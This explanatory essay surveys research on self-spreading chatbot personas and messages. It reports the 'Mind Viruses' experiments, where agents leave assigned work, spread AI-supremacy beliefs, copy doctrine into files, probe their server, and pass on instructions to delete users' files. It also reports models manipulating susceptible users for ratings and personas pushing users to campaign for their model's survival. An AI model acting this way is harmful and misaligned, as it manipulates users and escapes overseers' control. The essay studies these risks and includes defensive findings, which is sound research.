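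GPT-4o, the model in nearly all of Lopez's cases, behaved differently in a similar test. When she paired two fresh copies, they produced long bulleted advice on consulting stakeholders. Someone else ran about thirty such conversations and never got a spiral persona. Lopez found that the personas were hard to bring out in a test, but that conversations reliably became mystical once one was present. Something in the users' long chats was apparently needed to bring out a persona.

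All these models learned from decades of mystical writing and science fiction about machines that wake up, and from chatbot transcripts older than 2025. Their shared themes could come from that material. The Gemma and Claude results count only against the narrower idea that each spiral persona descends from an earlier one. One of the most striking details is the personas' shared use of the word "ache", and Lopez wanted to find out whether they had arrived at it independently or picked it up from one another.

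She also roughly tested how much the personas' symbols convey. She gave several models one message, written almost entirely in emojis and mathematical signs, and asked what it meant. Most of the interpretations involved cycles, freedom of thought and community, but the details varied widely. Kimi K2 interpreted it as notes on protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it had no meaning. A message this vague would be a poor way to pass on a precise doctrine, but it might prompt a model to produce themes it already tends towards.

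### Sydney's afterlife in training data

The best evidence that a persona can pass from one model to another through training comes from Sydney, a persona that users of Microsoft's Bing search chatbot met in early 2023. Sydney became famous for its emotional outbursts and unusual attitude to people. Microsoft changed the system within weeks, but users and journalists had already published Sydney's conversations, and developers later trained new models on text that included them.

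In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) collected 4,536 stories from twelve models to trace what remained of Sydney, the Bing chatbot's persona. They asked for fairy tales about pairs of animals with a hidden message, often about humans and AI. Each model wrote without a persona, with Bing's original long instructions, and after being told only that it was Sydney. The short instruction works on newer models because they learned about the character in training. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half the requests under the original instructions but played Sydney freely when given only the name.

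The original Sydney repeated nearly identical phrases one after another, probably because Microsoft had set the system's word-selection method badly. Milička and Bednářová found the same repetition in a Sydney story by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which doesn't have that fault. This suggests copying, just as shared mistakes help scholars trace the ancestry of manuscripts because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd slip independently. However, this is a single example, not a count across the whole collection, and models could also have learned about Sydney from articles describing it.

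The stories also contain signs of rebuilding. When a story included an octopus, the models tended to make it represent the AI, sometimes naming it Loom, and they favoured weaving as an image for AI elsewhere too. People circulated Sydney's words because they found them fascinating, and a model can play Sydney on request, as it can play Sherlock Holmes, so Sydney's survival does not show that it spreads itself.

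### The "Mind Viruses" experiments

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether messages can spread by persuading models to pass them on. The hosts were AI agents, language models that can carry out several steps by themselves and use tools to do things like read files and run commands. No human users were involved. To develop messages that spread well, the researchers had a language model write variants, tried them on agents, and had the model alter the more successful ones for another round. They used Kimi K2.5 to write the messages because Claude models refused.

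In one set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One had a belief to spread and could only send messages. The beliefs were concern for whales, concern for AI welfare, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. Before the end, the other five agents learned that their memory of the session was about to be wiped and that they could save notes. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly promoted the belief.

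Concern for whales spread easily. A team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents left its assigned work to write software for translating whale calls, and planned to contact whale researchers but had no email. Belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. Some Gemini agents wrote programs to copy the doctrine into other files, and infected agents often discussed converting or "purging" those that had not adopted it. The more dangerous actions were rare. In one of twenty trials, agents tried to query the settings of the server they were running on.

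Much of this spread came directly from the original carrier. Far fewer agents took up the belief when the carrier could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

### Messages that survive ten hops

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether a message could keep spreading without its first carrier by building chains of up to ten hops. At each hop, an infected agent met a fresh one, and each had ten turns. The researchers then wiped the conversation, leaving only the agents' files. If the new agent's files held enough to make it pass the message on, it met another fresh agent in the next hop. One of these files, the identity file, was shown to the agent at the start of every session as a description of who it was, and the agent could rewrite it.

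The beliefs bred for the coding team did badly here, so the researchers bred new versions on short chains, selecting for both spread and faithful content. Many messages still lost their content but spread just as well. One began as a claim that AI agents depend on American civilisation and ended as a remark about the Linux software they ran on. Another began as advocacy for AI rights and ended as a promise to treat the next agent as real. The messages became blander because agents reworded them and mixed them with the helpful personality already in their identity files.

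This is what Sperber would expect when each host rebuilds an idea. But the messages that survived many hops with their content intact tended to include instructions to copy at least part of the text word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these messages to quines, computer programs that print their own source code. Chain letters, which ask the reader to make copies, are a more familiar example. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its identity file with the text, while Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less often and usually kept the text in separate files.

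The researchers also bred messages that asked for an action instead of a belief. The four actions ranged from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four messages spread on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, at rates that stayed nearly constant after the first few hops.

The message spread more often when the carrier had stored it in its identity file. In that case 55 per cent of meetings produced a new infected agent, compared with 17 per cent when the message was in another file. The main reason was that carriers who had stored it in another file failed to mention it in 68 per cent of meetings, compared with 23 per cent for those who had it in their identity file. However, the agents chose where to store the text, so those that kept it out of their identity files may also have been less convinced by it.

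If each carrier meets *k* uninfected agents and infects each with probability *p*, it produces *kp* new carriers on average. The number of carriers grows only if *kp* is greater than 1, so *k* must be greater than 1/*p*. Each carrier must therefore meet at least two agents at an infection rate of 55 per cent, where 1/*p* is about 1.8, and at least six at 17 per cent, where it is about 5.9.

With two meetings, each generation would be only 1.1 times the size of the last, and if the meetings are independent, a chain started by one agent would die out about two times in three. With three meetings, the factor rises to 1.65, which gives about 150 carriers in the tenth generation. These figures assume an endless supply of new agents that are equally easy to persuade.

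### Resistance and the simulated social network

Some models hardly took part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the action messages from its own identity file and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as easy to infect with action messages as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so greater ability didn't guarantee resistance. Newer models have come out since these tests.

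Agents with an empty identity file were easier to infect, and coding tasks often distracted agents from passing the message on. A short paragraph warning agents about patterns of thought that spread themselves gave almost complete immunity, even against new messages the researchers bred to overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded their infected partners to remove the message.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a message had to spread through public posts. Their breeding method failed to produce a message that could spread this way. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the message until its reposts no longer infected other agents. The researchers got moderate spread only by adding an ordinary computer virus that overwrote the identity file, so copying no longer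 depended on persuading agents. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no sign that any had been very successful.

This experiment is the closest to the forums that Lopez studied, but on those forums people do the copying. A user may paste a seed out of affection, curiosity or loyalty, and the success rates for agents can't predict how often that happens.

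### The recurring "viral persona"

The bred messages had a distinctive style regardless of topic. They were full of references to resonance, echoes, consciousness, survival after memory loss, and agents as "nodes" in a network. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a "viral persona" and note that it resembles both Lopez's cases and Claude's spiritual bliss conversations.

Language models seem to associate this style with the idea of a self-spreading message even before selection has favoured messages that spread well. When the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write new messages without any selection, the themes were about as common as in the messages bred through selection. Resonance appeared in 29 per cent of the new messages and 22 per cent of the bred ones, and consciousness or persistence in 96 and 99 per cent. When the researchers removed hints such as the mention of memory wipes from the instructions,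 the figure for consciousness fell to 53 per cent, but the style did not disappear. Most other models they tried also used it, though Llama 3.3 was a notable exception.

The style may still help somewhat. Messages stripped of it spread less well on average, especially harmful ones, although some still spread well. The researchers found a direction in two models' internal activity corresponding to the style, and strengthening it made the models contact other agents more often. The researchers caution that this direction may partly reflect the stronger appeals to spread in the messages they used to find it.

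These results separate better candidates for a replicator from worse ones, which neither Lopez's persona nor Douglas's broad pattern does. The spirals and talk of awakening are poor candidates, because models readily produce them on their own. Seeds and spores are better candidates, because people paste them from one chat to another and changes in the wording can be copied too. But selection also requires that some of those changes make people more likely to repost them. To show that seeds have evolved this way, someone would have to collect dated versions, work out which descended from which, and check whether the changes that encouraged reposting became more common.

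## What makes the persona steer its user

A cuckoo chick begs fast because chicks that begged too slowly starved and left no descendants. Nobody has shown that similar selection explains why a chatbot persona asks its user to post manifestos or move it to another model. Such requests could come from selection among texts, from training that rewards a model for pleasing people, or mostly from the users themselves, because they already believe that an AI can wake up and need help. All three could contribute, but we would expect different results from each when a developer changes or withdraws a model.

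### Selection and the cost of harm

Parasitologists use a simple model to work out how much harm a parasite should do. Hosts drop out of circulation at a rate *m* for reasons unrelated to the parasite, and the parasite's virulence removes them at an additional rate *v*. An infected host therefore stays in circulation for an average time of 1/(*m* + *v*). If it infects others at a rate β during that time, the number of new infections it causes is

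R₀ = β(*v*) / (*m* + *v*)

The rate β depends on *v* because a parasite that takes more from its host can usually make more copies of itself. Suppose each extra unit of harm adds a little less transmission than the one before, so that β = *b*√*v*, where *b* is a constant. The slope of R₀ then has the same sign as *m* − *v*, so R₀ rises until *v* = *m* and falls after that. The parasite therefore spreads most when it removes hosts as fast as they would have dropped out anyway. This peak depends on the assumed curve, and there would be none if transmission rose in direct proportion to harm.

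For personas, *m* is the rate at which users lose interest, and *v* is the rate at which harm stops them from spreading the pattern. If a tenth of users would lose interest each month anyway, the pattern spreads most when harm stops another tenth. In this model, losing sleep, savings or friends doesn't reduce spread as long as the user keeps posting.

Posts also stay online after their author stops. Suppose a user publishes a manifesto early on, and it eventually brings in *a*√*v* new users whatever happens to its author. Then

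R₀ = *b*√*v* / (*m* + *v*) + *a*√*v*

At *v* = *m* the first term has stopped rising but the second has not, so some further harm helps the pattern spread. If, at that point, the manifesto brings in more than a quarter as many users as direct contact does, the peak disappears and more harm always increases the spread.

This depends on the user posting before the harm takes effect. If a user posts steadily, lasting text makes each post more productive, but losing the user still ends the supply of posts, and the peak stays at *v* = *m*. Sebastian Bonhoeffer, Richard Lenski and Dieter Ebert made a similar point about long-lived spores in "The Curse of the Pharaoh" (1996). Lopez's timeline is closer to the steady case, because posting starts about a month after the awakening and builds up over the next two months. A persona that incapacitated its user in the first weeks would lose most of its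 publicity.

### Four routes and four predictions

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for personas. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas argues qualitatively that the harm should depend on how a pattern spreads. A long private relationship resembles direct contact between hosts and favours patterns that leave the user well enough to keep coming back. Public evangelism is more like malaria carried by a mosquito, since the user has to function only long enough to post. Visibly unwell people make poor recruiters, but a psychotic break can attract attention, so dramatic harm might sometimes help the pattern spread.

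A persona that spreads through text aimed at the training data of future models doesn't depend on the user after the upload, so it can do more harm to the user than on other routes and still spread. When AIs pass a pattern among themselves, selection no longer limits harm to people at all. It doesn't necessarily favour harm either, though Douglas notes that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals.

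A well-known incident resembles the training-data route on a small scale. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* recounts that in May 2024 Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AIs were soon citing the article. This kind of loop can run much faster than one that depends on training a new model, because an AI that searches the web can cite a new page without retraining.

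Douglas made four predictions for the following year or so:

- Distinct strains should appear, each suited to its own route or audience.
- Features that help a pattern spread, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, should persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols should drift.
- If developers suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months.
- Harm should split into very mild and very severe cases, with fewer in between.

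He considers the first the easiest to refute. A phenomenon that still looked uniform in late 2026, with the same style and the same kind of user, would be evidence against strong selection. Personas that mixed several routes would also count against the parasite model.

Lopez found that dyads were already often combining several kinds of project in 2025. One private exchange between two AI personas, which she decoded for CivAI, included a schedule for public evangelism, with three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week. TechRepublic was still describing the same spirals, hidden knowledge and AI rights in August 2026. This uniformity also counts against Douglas, but only weakly, because the article mostly looks back at the cases of 2025 and he had warned that a small population might not have gone through enough generations to diverge.

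The spiral style has been more stable than he expected, but the "Mind Viruses" experiments found that models readily produce it without any selection. Other styles are possible. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* describes an agent on Moltbook that took the title "The Shellbreaker" and founded a faith, but this doesn't show that an older pattern changed its appearance.

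TechRepublic reports that newer models can still produce the behaviour under some conditions, but this doesn't show that personas adapted to countermeasures by avoiding detection. The encoded messages Lopez found date from before OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good, and well-disguised personas would be hard to count. The prediction about harm is even harder to test with public cases. Contented users have little reason to report anything and disasters make the news, so cases between these extremes would seem to be missing even if they existed.

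Some of the most serious reported cases involved private relationships with a chatbot, although Douglas expects personas that get people to post a lot to do more harm than those in private relationships. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini drew a Florida man into a planned mission near Miami airport before his suicide in October 2025. Google says that Gemini identified itself as an AI and referred him to crisis services many times. A character in xAI's Grok reportedly told a man in Northern Ireland that people were coming to kill him, and he went outside at 3 a.m. with a hammer and a knife. Severe cases are more likely to lead to lawsuits and news reports, so these examples can't establish which kind of persona is worse on average. They do suggest that a chatbot can steer someone forcefully without getting them to spread anything.

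Besides the free mixing of patterns, Douglas lists several ways the comparison with biology could fail. Models disappear within months, and developers can change the whole environment. A model can also reason about what would persuade people, which parasites cannot do. A commenter thought this last difference undermined most of the predictions, because an AI could improve its message without selection. Douglas replied that people developed good ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, and that selection would probably still produce much of the improvement here, though he was very unsure of this.

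### Training for approval

Developers refine a chatbot by scoring its answers and training it to give more of the kind that score well. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. In May it explained that it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the effect of the scores that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a trial seemed to like the update.

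*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay partly drafted by an AI, gives a harsher account, in which the safety team flagged the sycophancy immediately and OpenAI released the update anyway. According to the essay, people who tested the update also came back more often. The two accounts differ over what the company knew, but in both, users rewarded the behaviour.

The April update came too late to have started the surge in spiral personas. The 27 March update may have had a milder form of the same fault, but OpenAI's explanation covered only the April one.

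*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, showed that training for user approval can produce steering as well as flattery. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and requests for advice. The models learned to manipulate users to win good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. Although the users were simulated and the models are now old, if GPT-4o had learned something similar, spiral personas would cluster among people drawn to mysticism, as Lopez observed, without any need for a replicator.

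A commenter under *Persona Parasitology* attributes spiral talk to training data and rewards for engagement. Models learn from a great deal of vaguely spiritual writing, which some people find extremely engaging. A model rewarded for engagement would easily learn to produce more of it when a conversation was already heading that way. Learning to lead receptive users there would be harder but possible. Making a user more receptive over several months would require rewards that spanned many conversations, which the commenter thought was beyond GPT-4o. On this account, the spores and coded messages are mostly "window-dressing" that makes the conversations more interesting.

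A mystical persona may emerge without a reward. In Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as an assistant. Emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about the model's identity moved the models away from that role, while coding and writing tasks moved them much less. When the researchers pushed the activity far away from the assistant role, the models often adopted a mystical, theatrical style. They did not test GPT-4o, but the conversations that caused the drift closely resemble those in which spiral personas appeared.

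Once a persona has appeared, its own words help keep it going. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of the feedback between chatbots and users with false beliefs. The users introduced delusional ideas in short bursts, and the chatbots sustained them for much longer. The largest influence in the exchange was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

Training for approval doesn't obviously explain why a persona would ask its user to spread seeds. A good rating in one conversation doesn't reward the model for what the user later posts on Reddit. The model may be continuing a story, since trapped AIs in science fiction ask for freedom and look for others of their kind. People also post only a tiny fraction of what chatbots write to them, and they are more likely to post text that includes a request to be posted. Such requests would therefore be common on forums even if they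 were rare in private chats. This is a kind of selection, but it needs only one round and doesn't require seeds to become better at spreading.

### What the users believe

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, objected that Lopez's users are misguided altruists. A text needs no special power to make people share it if they believe it comes from a suffering mind. Nostalgebraist found the spiral writings intensely boring and doubted that anyone would spread them for their style. Even flattery depends partly on belief, because it appeals more to someone who doesn't know that the model flatters everyone.

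Lopez replied that willing hosts are still hosts. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who had written about selection among personas before the surge, defended her approach by arguing that the spread of an idea can be studied apart from its truth. Whether or not the personas are sentient, those that claim to be will spread better, so the claim will become common.

Nostalgebraist answered that this reasoning already relies on psychology. Claims of sentience spread well only because people tend to believe them and want to help. The theory can't predict what will spread without an account of why people pass on one idea and ignore hundreds of others.

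Nostalgebraist is right that psychology is needed, but that doesn't rule out parasitism. Biologists worked out how reed warblers judge their chicks' hunger, and this showed how a cuckoo chick exploits them. A warbler feeding a cuckoo could also be called a misguided altruist. The important difference is that cuckoo calls evolved to exploit the way warblers judge hunger, whereas a persona may only have repeated what its user already wanted to hear.

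Another commenter questioned whether the AI had planted the inflated sense of importance that Lopez saw in many users, saying that people in such cases typically already thought of themselves as brilliant and overlooked. Public posts can't settle this, since most begin after the awakening. Settling it would take complete chat logs that start before the user or the persona first mentioned a special mission.

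### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o twice, which provides a rough test of three explanations. If spiral personas depend mainly on how one model was trained, new cases should become rare once that model is gone. If they are patterns that can occur in any model, they should spread to other models and keep drawing in new users. If they depend on users' beliefs, committed users should carry on, at least for a while, with whatever model they can get.

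OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Lopez noticed that the phenomenon subsided from that month. GPT-4o's absence was too brief to be the only cause, but most people now got GPT-5 by default, and many users suspected that the restored GPT-4o was a weakened version.

OpenAI retired the model for good on 13 February 2026, and posts about Spiralism fell sharply. The commenter who favours the training explanation thinks the clearest evidence for it is that new cases seem to have stopped appearing on a large scale. The fall is evidence against a pattern that spreads easily from model to model, but weaker evidence against one that spreads with difficulty, since parasites also die out when they lose their main host.

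In December 2025, two months before the final retirement, Lopez revisited the accounts she had tracked and found about half still active. Because of that timing, the figure is weak evidence of how the retirement affected them. Later reports that give the same proportion may rest on her count. There is also no comparison with other newly enthusiastic Reddit users, many of whom would presumably have lost interest within a few months anyway.

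The campaign to bring GPT-4o back is the clearest case of users pressing a developer on a model's behalf. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" found it unsettling that many of the private messages asking for the model's return were "clearly written by 4o". Lopez at first thought the model had hit on such a successful tactic by luck, but later became less sure.

But people who use a chatbot for most of their writing will also use it to write complaints. If they ask GPT-4o to help save GPT-4o, it will write a plea for its own survival even if it never raised the subject. So the fact that GPT-4o wrote the messages doesn't show that it started the campaign.

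Much of the support looks like ordinary attachment. OpenAI had warned, in a report quoted by PolitiFact, that users "might form social relationships with the AI". The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) describes a Reddit group of 48,000 people with AI partners. Most of them firmly defended GPT-4o and complained that its successors lacked emotion and understanding. According to PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026), some were trying to move their companions elsewhere before the deadline. Lopez found that romantic role-play did not predict spiral personas, so many of these campaigners probably never had one.

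The committed group was small compared with ChatGPT's total user base. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o every day. If that is a share of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, it comes to about 800,000. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model. That number is equal to less than 3 per cent of 800,000. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o after August, so other users may have wanted it too.

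People have campaigned to keep products that could not ask for their help. In 1985, Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe after less than three months of complaints about the new one. A screenshot reported by the Daily Dot suggests that GPT-4o's final instructions were to reassure distressed users and present its retirement as "positive, safe, and beneficial", which would have worked against the second campaign. If the screenshot is genuine and the model complied, people kept protesting even while GPT-4o was reassuring them about its retirement.

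Some personas may still have urged their users to campaign, and chat logs from before each withdrawal could show how many did. But the restoration brought back every GPT-4o character, including those that had never asked for anything, so it gave no advantage to the seeds or spores that were best at recruiting campaigners. The campaign benefited the model, which stayed available for another six months because enough people had grown fond of it.
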